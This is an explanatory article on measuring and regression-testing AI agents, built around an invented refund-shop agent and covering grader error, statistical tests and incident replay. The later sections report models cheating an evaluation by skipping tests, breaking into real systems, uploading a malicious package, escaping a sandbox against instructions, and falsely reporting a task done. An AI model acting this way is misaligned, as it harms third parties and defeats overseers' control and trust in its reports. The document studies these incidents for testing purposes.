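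Over 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described errors in the customer's cart or in confirming the order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate, which the company had set to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. This is a small study by a company of its own product, and other companies' graders may do better or worse. The shop can easily check for the same fault by putting a few deliberately bad transcripts through its grader and gate and seeing whether they are blocked.

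### Actions that succeed and results that are wrong

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and four universities that tests agents on work like the shop's. It has 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support, and each of 18 models attempted every workflow 20 times. At the end of each trial, code compares the database with the expected state and fails the trial if any change is wrong, missing or extra. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its trials.

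Li and colleagues then asked how many failures a more lenient grader would have accepted. They applied three looser checks to 79,853 failed trials from 12 models, with each check adding a condition to the one before.

| Looser check | Share of failed trials that would pass |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation normally | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call to a tool that changes data | 80.9% |
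| The last tool response also contained no error | 67.2% |

Two-thirds of the failures would therefore look like finished work to anyone who read only the end of the conversation and the list of tool calls. In those trials, a call could still have had the wrong contents, or an earlier call could have failed. In a separate classification of 14 models' failures, an average of 79.9% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or a fruitless search from which the agent never recovered. In one such failure, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to a program, received an error message, and told the employee that the upgrade was done.

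Li and colleagues classified an average of 10.3% of failures as cases where a call that changes data succeeded but left the wrong final state. They gave each failure only one label and considered this one last, so the true share may be higher. In one car insurance example, a customer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looked up her history, which showed two extensions in the past year, the most her account allowed. It then granted a third, which broke the policy even though every call worked.

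Thinkingbox also misses some errors. On 477 of the 507 tasks it checks only the database, so an agent that issued the right refund but told the customer the wrong amount would pass. Li and colleagues accepted this to keep model graders, whose verdicts vary, out of most scores.

### How grader errors change the failure rate

Suppose that *f* is the agent's true failure rate, *d* is the share of bad trials that the grader detects, and *a* is the share of good trials that it wrongly fails. The failure rate that appears in the report, *r*, is on average:

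*r* = *d* × *f* + *a* × (1 − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation in terms of pass rates. For example, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good trials might grade 10,000 trials.

| | True failure rate 5% | True failure rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trials | 500 | 10 |
| Bad trials the grader catches | 450 | 9 |
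| Bad trials it passes | 50 | 1 |
| Good trials it fails | 190 | 200 |
| Failures in the report | 640 (6.4%) | 209 (2.1%) |
| Share of those that are false | 30% | 96% |

The grader is equally accurate in both columns. The share of reported failures that are false rises because good trials outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 in the first column and by 999 to 1 in the second. A perfect agent would appear to fail 2% of the time. If this grader had marked the shop's regression suite, a perfect agent would have scored 196 out of 200 on average, the same score the shop reported.

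This grader overstates the failure rate of any agent that truly fails less than 16.7% of the time and understates it for agents that fail more often. This narrows the measured difference between good and bad agents.

People can remove the false failures by rereading every trial that the grader failed. False passes are harder to find. At a true failure rate of 5%, the 50 missed failures lie among 9,360 passes, and someone who reads 100 of those at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one.

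### Correcting the reported rate

If the shop knows *a* and *d*, it can turn the formula round:

*f* = (*r* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

A reported failure rate of 6.4% then gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders. If the reported rate is lower than *a*, the corrected rate is negative. The shop would then enter zero, but this grader would be too crude to measure a failure rate that small.

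The shop has to estimate *a* and *d* from a calibration set, which consists of trials that both people and the grader have graded. Suppose people grade 100 good and 100 bad trials, and the grader wrongly fails 2 of the good ones and catches 90 of the bad ones. Even if the shop had an unlimited number of other trials, Lee and colleagues' method would put the true failure rate anywhere between 0.2% and 7.5%, with 95% confidence. Most of that uncertainty comes from *a*, since most trials are good. With 1,000 good trials in the calibration set and the same error rates, the range narrows to between 3.9% and 6.0%. For an agent that rarely fails, people should therefore spend most of their grading time on good trials.

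The correction also needs a reasonably good grader. As *d* falls towards *a*, the grader's verdicts become little better than guesses and the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected scores then become unreliable and can even rank the worse of two models higher. In the extreme case, the gate on the coffee-ordering agent flagged no conversations, good or bad, so no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

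### How well model graders agree with people

Researchers usually report how often a model grader and a person agree, but that figure does not show which way the errors go. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. False failures made up 10.8% of all answers and false passes 0.9%. The pass rate would have been 62.1% according to the model grader, compared with 72% according to the raters. The raters were two of the study's authors, who could see the official answers but were not legal experts.

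Agreement can also be high by chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model grader with a rule-based check of whether evidence supported agents' answers, and the two agreed 77.6% of the time. The model accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%, so random verdicts at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, was only 0.09. The problem is worse for a regression suite. If 98% of trials are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch no failures.

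Li and colleagues checked their own simulated customers for errors, because an agent may fail through no fault of its own if a simulated customer invents an order number. Two language models searched 19,390 customer messages for invented or contradictory facts and flagged 6.3% of them. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. Both judged every unflagged message sound, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. About half of the reviewed flags were therefore false, as one would expect when such errors are rare.

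Experts also disagree with each other on some questions. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. A model grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 10 pairs and 50 judgments. If two experts would often disagree about whether a refund message was "empathetic", a more accurate grader won't help, and the shop needs a clearer criterion.

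Model graders do worst on long transcripts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The graders agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow checks, such as one on reading files, but less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action in the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark of web agents, in which three model graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the whole cause, since long runs may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

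### Why a new grader breaks a trend line

Milletarì and Kundu define an agent's probability of success for a fixed agent and a fixed grader, so a pass rate from a new grader measures something slightly different. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate was 5% last month, and the grader described above reported 6.4%. The shop then buys a better grader, which catches 98% of failures and wrongly fails only 0.5% of good trials. This month the agent's true failure rate is 6%, but the new grader reports 6.35%, so the reported failure rate falls slightly even though the true rate has risen by a fifth.

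The shop can avoid this by keeping last month's transcripts and final databases and running the new grader on them. The new grader would give 5.4% for last month, so the rise to 6.35% would be visible. Without the old records, the shop should start a new line on the chart.

Keeping the same grader does not fully solve the problem, because its error rates depend on what it is grading. If a new version of the agent holds longer conversations, the grader may miss more of its failures or reject more of its successes. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents that differed in this way and corrected their scores with one fixed pair of error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and none of the 250 attempts ranked all four agents correctly.

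Ameur and colleagues recommend that people audit a random sample of the trials in each evaluation. In the simplest version, suppose the grader fails 64 of 1,000 trials, or 6.4%, and people recheck 100 of the 1,000 at random. They find that the grader failed two good trials and passed one bad one, so it overcounted failures by one in 100, and the corrected rate is 5.4%. A correction based on 100 trials is rough, but it is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes, because the audited trials are a random sample of those the report counts. In the simulation, a more refined version kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

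## What a regression is and how to tell one from chance

A regression is a loss of previously acceptable behaviour after a change. Suppose the refund shop builds a broader suite of 1,000 tasks, 50 of them in Spanish. It runs each task once on the old version of its agent and once on a new one.

| Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in Spanish | 45 (90%) | 33 (66%) | 2 | 14 |
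| 950 in other languages | 855 (90%) | 882 (92.8%) | 53 | 26 |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 915 (91.5%) | 55 | 40 |

The overall pass rate rises by 1.5 points, but the pass rate in Spanish falls by 24 points. The Spanish tasks are a slice of the suite, meaning a group of tasks with a feature in common, and a small slice can get much worse without pulling down the average. In the other languages the pass rate rises, but 26 tasks that the old version passed fail in the new version. Such a task is called a newly failing case, or a "negative flip" in the research literature.

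A fall in the average pass rate means more failures overall, and a fall in one slice means worse service for one group of customers. A newly failing case can matter even when every average rises, because someone may have relied on that task working. The shop should decide which of these count as regressions before it looks at the results. It also has to work out which changes are due to chance.

### Updates that break what people rely on

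*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

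In a test of this idea, online workers played a game for money with an AI assistant that labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the assistant earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its labels would break even. They could make money only by learning where it went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% for some workers. They earned more if the update added no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than workers whose assistant had stayed at 80%.

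Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. In the shop's suite, the score is 860/900, or 95.6%.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term "negative flip" for an image that an old classifier got right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images and fix as many, leaving accuracy unchanged. In one experiment, training a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had got right, cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely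 changed accuracy. A shop that rents its model can't train it this way, but the provider could.

Published rates of negative flips can have different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all tasks, which gives 40/1,000, or 4.0%, for the shop. Other researchers divide by the tasks the old version passed, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%.

### Newly failing cases in language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in small open language models. They studied five updates within model families, and each raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the analysed tasks, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved.

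Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which tasks an update would break. On multiple-choice questions, the broken tasks tended to be ones where the old model had low confidence in its answer. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence often predicted breakage little better than chance. A developer therefore can't safely retest only the tasks where the old model had low confidence.

These models date from 2023 to 2025, but newer ones behave similarly. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with people's. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but with one set of instructions it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

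Whether an update is an improvement can depend on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with people on one collection of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under simple grading instructions, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under instructions that broke the judgment into several questions. The shop therefore has to test a new model with the shop's own instructions, whether that model answers customers or grades the tests.

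Small updates need testing too. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues found in *MUSCLE* (2024) that negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Changes outside the language model can also cause regressions. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines queries that break when a developer replaces the retriever, which finds relevant documents. In the shop, the retriever would be the software that looks up the refund policy.

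### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Whether a model has regressed can depend on how a regression is defined. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found large declines on some tasks. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour (how the model responds to a given prompt) but not a loss of capability (what the model is able to do).

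One of the tests asked whether a number was prime. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which are numbers that can be divided into smaller factors. Their final results give these scores:

| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
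| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it seemed to get much worse at identifying primes and better at identifying composites. Answering this way scores about 50% on an even mix of the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites of their own and concluded that both versions were only guessing, with the March version usually guessing "prime" and the June version "composite". However, they had left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues' composites included easier numbers, such as 16,450, which the March version could recognize as composite because it is even. The fall from 84% to 51% is therefore a real loss on ordinary numbers, even if neither version could handle the hard ones. One likely cause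 is that the June version had stopped working through the problem in writing, although the prompt asked it to. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The other disputed test used 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's unedited answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display the code but prevent it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. With only 50 problems, that gain could be chance, but there was no sign that the code itself had got worse.

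Narayanan and Kapoor were right that these results did not show a loss of programming ability. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model. For a deployed system, such a change is a regression. If the refund agent starts writing amounts in a format that the payment tool rejects, customers don't get their money, however capable the model is. Distinguishing capability from behaviour still helps in choosing a repair, because a new line in the instructions may restore a format, while a lost capability may require a different model.

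### Why the same system gives different results

Chen and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary between runs of the same version, a check that many comparisons lack. GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed on 27% of the questions between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so most of the change was not random.

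The model's random choice of words, the simulated customer, and the model grader all add variation, and a tool may respond more slowly on one run than on another.

The serving hardware is another source of variation, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. A language model does a huge number of such sums for every word. Servers divide the work among many processors and handle several users' requests in one batch, so the order of the sums can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

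In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the combined effect on coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. One agent at temperature zero scored 19.8% on one run and 25.2% on another.

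They also located the point where two runs on the same task first differed, which was typically within the first 1% of the text. In one example at temperature zero, an agent had to add a feature to a program. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and succeeded.

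Results on individual tasks vary much more than the average does. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues ran a coding agent six times on the same benchmark. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once, so it often solved different tasks in different runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

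We can estimate how many newly failing cases chance alone will produce. If a task passes with probability *p*, it passes on one run and fails on the next with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance that the task contributes to the number of passes in a run. The expected number of newly failing cases between two runs of an unchanged system is therefore the square of the standard deviation of the number of passes. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the typical standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. The square of 7.5 is about 56, so two runs of the same unchanged agent would show about 56 newly failing cases and about 56 newly fixed ones.

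### How far off a pass rate can be

A confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured a pass rate. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated evaluations. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. In the shop's regression suite, 196 of 200 trials passed, which gives an interval of 95.0% to 99.2%. If 192 pass next month, the interval will be 92.3% to 98.0%. The fall from 98% to 96% could easily be chance.

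These intervals treat the 200 trials as if each came from a different task. In fact there are 40 tasks with five trials each, and repeating a task gives no information about requests that the suite leaves out. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a suite has *M* tasks with *N* trials of each, the variance of its pass rate is:

*τ*²/*M* + *w*/(*M* × *N*)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the tasks' true pass probabilities, a measure of how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The within-task variation *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. More trials reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the pass rate.

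Suppose the average pass rate is 85% and *τ* is 0.3. Then *τ*² is 0.09 and *w* is 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.09, or 0.0375.

| Test | Total trials | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 times each | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |

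To estimate how the agent will do on refund requests in general, the shop should run 1,000 different tasks once each. Running 50 tasks 20 times each also takes 1,000 trials, but the error is almost four times as large. If the shop wants to know whether the agent has got worse on the tasks already in the suite, only the last column matters, and the two methods are equally precise.

Treating repeated trials as new tasks can make a result look far more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Their formula gave a standard error of 7.3 points, while treating all 400 trials as separate tasks gave only 2.5 points. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests the shop cares about. If the shop chose them mainly from past complaints, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

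### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the shop can compare them task by task. In the suite of 1,000 tasks, both versions passed 860 and failed 45. Of the other 95, the new version fixed 55 and broke 40. Only these 95 tasks give information about which version is better.

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven if fixes and breakages were equally likely. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

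(55 − 40)² / (55 + 40) = 2.37

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. (An exact calculation gives 0.15.) The usual standard requires a p-value below 0.05, so the shop has not shown that the new version is better. It also hasn't shown that the versions are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.4.

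If the new version had fixed 15 tasks and broken none, the number of passes would also have risen from 900 to 915, but the p-value would be below 0.001. A test that uses only the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.25 in both cases. The confidence intervals around the two pass rates would also overlap in both cases, so overlapping intervals do not prove that nothing has changed.

The shop's new version is probably worse in Spanish and better in the other languages, and the overall result combines these opposite changes. The same test gives an exact p-value of 0.004 for Spanish, with 2 fixes and 14 breakages, and 0.003 for the other languages, with 53 fixes and 26 breakages.

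McNemar's test is for one trial of each task per version. With several trials, the shop can subtract each task's old pass rate from its new one and average the differences. In Milletarì and Kundu's banking-support results, the pass rates before and after training had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the gain of 14.5 points had a standard error of only 1.2 points. Much of the uncertainty in each pass rate comes from variation in task difficulty, which cancels out in the subtraction because both versions attempt the same tasks.

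The 40 newly failing tasks need a separate check. The shop can run the old version a second time and count the tasks that passed on the first run but failed on the second. If there are about 35, chance could explain most of the 40. To find the real breakages, the shop should then run those 40 tasks again on both versions and count only the new trials. It picked the tasks because the old version had passed and the new version had failed, so the original results exaggerate the difference.

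*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests applying to each task a rule that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. The rule divides the change by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96. Suppose the kettle task passed 18 of 20 trials with the old version and 12 of 20 with the new one. The pass rate fell by 0.30 with a standard error of 0.13. The ratio is 2.3, so the decline counts as reliable.

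Milletarì and Kundu applied a similar rule to the 507 tasks in their study. Although training had raised the average in every setting, the pass rate fell on 126 tasks, rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of these rises and falls were too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

### When every test must pass

Teams that test conventional software often block a release if a single test fails. This rule works badly for agents. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. All 200 pass in 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰), so the rule would block an unchanged agent 87% of the time. Engineers would soon ignore the rule or rerun the suite until everything passed.

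A common way to reduce false alarms is to give each test up to three tries and count it as passed if any of them succeeds. A test that normally passes 99% of the time then fails only once in a million runs, but the rule also hides real declines.

| True pass rate of one test | Chance of passing with one try | Chance of passing with up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
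| 70% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |

If the agent's success on the kettle task falls from 99% to 70%, 30% of customers with a cracked kettle will get the wrong result, but the test will still pass 97% of the time. Requiring all three tries to succeed, as pass^3 does, would cause more false alarms, because an unchanged agent would pass the whole suite in only 0.2% of runs.

The shop can keep the retries to help engineers investigate failures, but it should count the first attempts. Suppose it runs the suite every night and looks at each test's first attempts from the last 20 nights. A test with a true pass rate of 99% has a 0.1% chance of failing three or more of them, while a test whose rate has fallen to 70% has a 96% chance. If waiting 20 nights would be too risky for some tasks, the shop can run all 20 trials of those tasks before the release.

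### Pass, fail or inconclusive

In Bhardwaj's testing software, AgentAssay, the developer sets a minimum acceptable pass rate, and the software calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate from the trials. If the whole interval is at or above the minimum, the verdict is "pass". If it is entirely below, the verdict is "fail". Otherwise, it is "inconclusive".

Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". After 100, it runs from 83% to 94%, and the verdict is still "inconclusive". After 200, it runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent passes.

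To decide whether a new version has got worse, AgentAssay compares its pass rate with that of the old version, using these rules:

- The verdict is "fail" if chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall (a p-value below 0.05, for example) and the fall is at least as large as the developer's tolerance, *δ*.
- The verdict is "pass" if the p-value is not below that limit and there were enough trials to detect a fall of *δ* with high probability, such as 90%.
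- In all other cases, the verdict is "inconclusive".

Requiring enough trials prevents a team from getting a "pass" by hardly testing. Oddly, the rules also count a fall as "inconclusive" when it is too clear to be chance but smaller than *δ*, although more trials might only confirm that it is small. It would be more useful to report a small fall and let the person responsible for the release decide whether to accept it.

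Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of trials that each version needs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real fall, it is:

*n* = 8.56 × [*p*(old) × (1 − *p*(old)) + *p*(new) × (1 − *p*(new))] / *δ*²

The shop needs about 110 trials of each version to detect a fall from 98% to 88%, and about 1,240 of each to detect a fall from 98% to 96%. With only 200 trials, it can't tell whether next month's 96% is a real decline, so the right verdict is "inconclusive". The formula assumes the two sets of trials are unrelated, so comparing the versions task by task may require fewer trials.

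A sequential test can also reduce the number of trials, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The shop can't simply recalculate an ordinary p-value after every trial and stop when it drops below 0.05, because that would give it many chances to raise a false alarm. AgentAssay instead uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It keeps a running ratio of how well the two rates explain the results, starting at 1:

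- Each failure doubles the ratio, because failures are twice as likely at 80% as at 90%.
- Each pass multiplies the ratio by 8/9.
- If the ratio reaches 18, the test stops with a "fail". If it falls to about 0.105, the test stops with a "pass".

Five failures in a row are enough for a "fail", and 20 passes in a row are enough for a "pass". On average, the test takes about 54 trials at either rate, compared with 109 in Bhardwaj's example of a test with a fixed number of trials. (Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the paper's own formula gives 54.)

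Cost is the main obstacle to all of these methods. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 trials of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15. To save money, AgentAssay can also compare "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise each transcript as a short list of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time in cases where pass rates detected none. But a different fingerprint shows only that the agent is behaving differently, so someone still has to check whether it is performing worse.

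### Checking many slices

A developer who checks many slices will find some that look worse only by chance. Suppose the shop divides its suite into 20 slices, by language, product type and so on, and flags any slice with a p-value below 0.05. If nothing has changed and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. It then compares the next with 0.05/19, the one after with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too high. For example, if the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.02, the first two slices count as regressions and the third does not.

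The Spanish tasks' p-value of 0.004 would be strong evidence if Spanish were the only slice the shop had planned to check, but as the smallest of 20 p-values, it is above the corrected limit of 0.0025. Still, 14 breakages against 2 fixes is a warning that the agent's Spanish may have got worse, so the shop should run the 50 Spanish tasks again on both versions and analyse only the new trials. The ordinary limit of 0.05 applies to those trials because the shop is checking a single slice that it chose in advance.

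The same problem arises when the shop looks at individual tasks. Suppose the fall from 196 passes to 192 in the regression suite comes entirely from one task, which passed all five trials last month and only one of five this month. The p-value for that task alone is 0.024, but because the shop is comparing 40 tasks, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05/40, or 0.00125, so the evidence is too weak. Running 20 new trials of that task on each version would cost less than rerunning the whole suite, and would probably settle the question if the decline is as large as it looks.

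## Turning known failures into regression tests

A customer writes to the shop that a $240 coffee machine has stopped working after a week. The refund agent replies that it can refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. The customer answers that a manager named Dana approved the full amount by phone that morning, and the agent pays $240, although Dana had approved nothing. The shop discovers the payment nine days later, when an accountant compares the month's refunds with the database table where managers record approvals.

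The customer had no reason to complain, so nobody would have found this failure in the complaints inbox. Anthropic's guide warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. For a refund agent, it is also skewed towards wrongful refusals. If a shop builds its known-failure set (the regression tests based on past failures) only from complaints, the set will contain few overpayments.

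### Capturing the record

To recreate the conversation, the engineer first saves the transcript with every tool call and result, the versions of the model, instructions and tools, the settings, and the refund policy in force that day. She also needs the database as it was before the first message, which is easy to lose because the payment has since changed it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends keeping the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do. In one example, that text plainly showed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping some tests.

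The chain of thought can also mislead investigators. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had written that the systems were simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they believed this. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue. If the refund agent wrote "manager approval confirmed", the engineer still has to find out what made it accept the claim.

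The test then runs the new system on the old data. In Anthropic's course example, the software loads the code as it stood before the original job, copies in the current instructions, and deletes the test files so the agent can't find the checks. The shop can restore its database to the minute before the conversation, replace the customer's details with invented ones, and run any version of the agent on it.

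### Reproducing an intermittent failure

A single replay may not reproduce a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes in a footnote that when the company replayed situations in which one of its models had misbehaved, the model did not always repeat the behavior, partly because of randomness and partly because the company could not recreate the conditions exactly.

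Suppose the shop replays the whole conversation 20 times, with a simulated customer who makes the same claim about Dana, and the agent overpays six times. The engineer then restarts the conversation 20 times from the message that mentions Dana, and the agent overpays 11 times. When she deletes the sentence about Dana and runs it another 20 times, the agent never overpays. The false approval therefore triggers the overpayment.

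Anthropic used this method, which it calls resampling, on its own incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site most Python software is installed from. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the site was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, an internal research model had backed away from a target after realising it was a real company, but it did so in only about 5% of replays from that point, so the good outcome was probably luck.

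Restarting a conversation in the middle helps find the cause of a failure, but it works less well for testing a new version, which would have to continue one that the old version wrote. The permanent test should start from the customer's first message.

Rarer failures take more replays to reproduce. If the agent overpaid in only one such conversation in 50, 20 replays would miss the failure two-thirds of the time, and the shop would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the failure never recurs, the shop can write the test, because the original payment broke a rule.

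### Stating the broken rule

The agent's instructions required a manager's approval for refunds above $100 but didn't define what counted as approval. The shop has to settle that before it can write a test. It decides that the agent may refund more than $100 on an order only if the approvals table contains a manager's approval for that order and amount, regardless of what the customer says or sends.

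One of OpenAI's incidents also involved conflicting instructions. OpenAI had told an internal model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software meant to confine it, and posted the results on GitHub. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), an essay by a verification engineer, points out that OpenAI already had a written rule for such conflicts but did not mention it in its account of the incident. In the company's public test suite, the general rule on whose instructions take priority had 47 test prompts, while the clause on authority that a user implicitly delegates had none. OpenAI's internal tests might cover that clause.

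A test can easily be stricter than the rule it checks. SWE-bench and its successors grade program repairs using tests from the change that originally fixed the fault, and those tests sometimes require details that are missing from the task description. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for this problem. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks that people had already audited, they flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failed solutions passed. The shop would make this mistake if it copied the repaired agent's reply, "I have asked our duty manager", into a test and failed any agent that passed the request on in different words.

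A test can also demand too little. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.8% of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original test tried only text passwords, so it passed 25 solutions that did not handle any other kind. If the shop's test checks only that the agent doesn't pay exactly $240, an agent that pays $239 will pass.

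### Variants and matching cases

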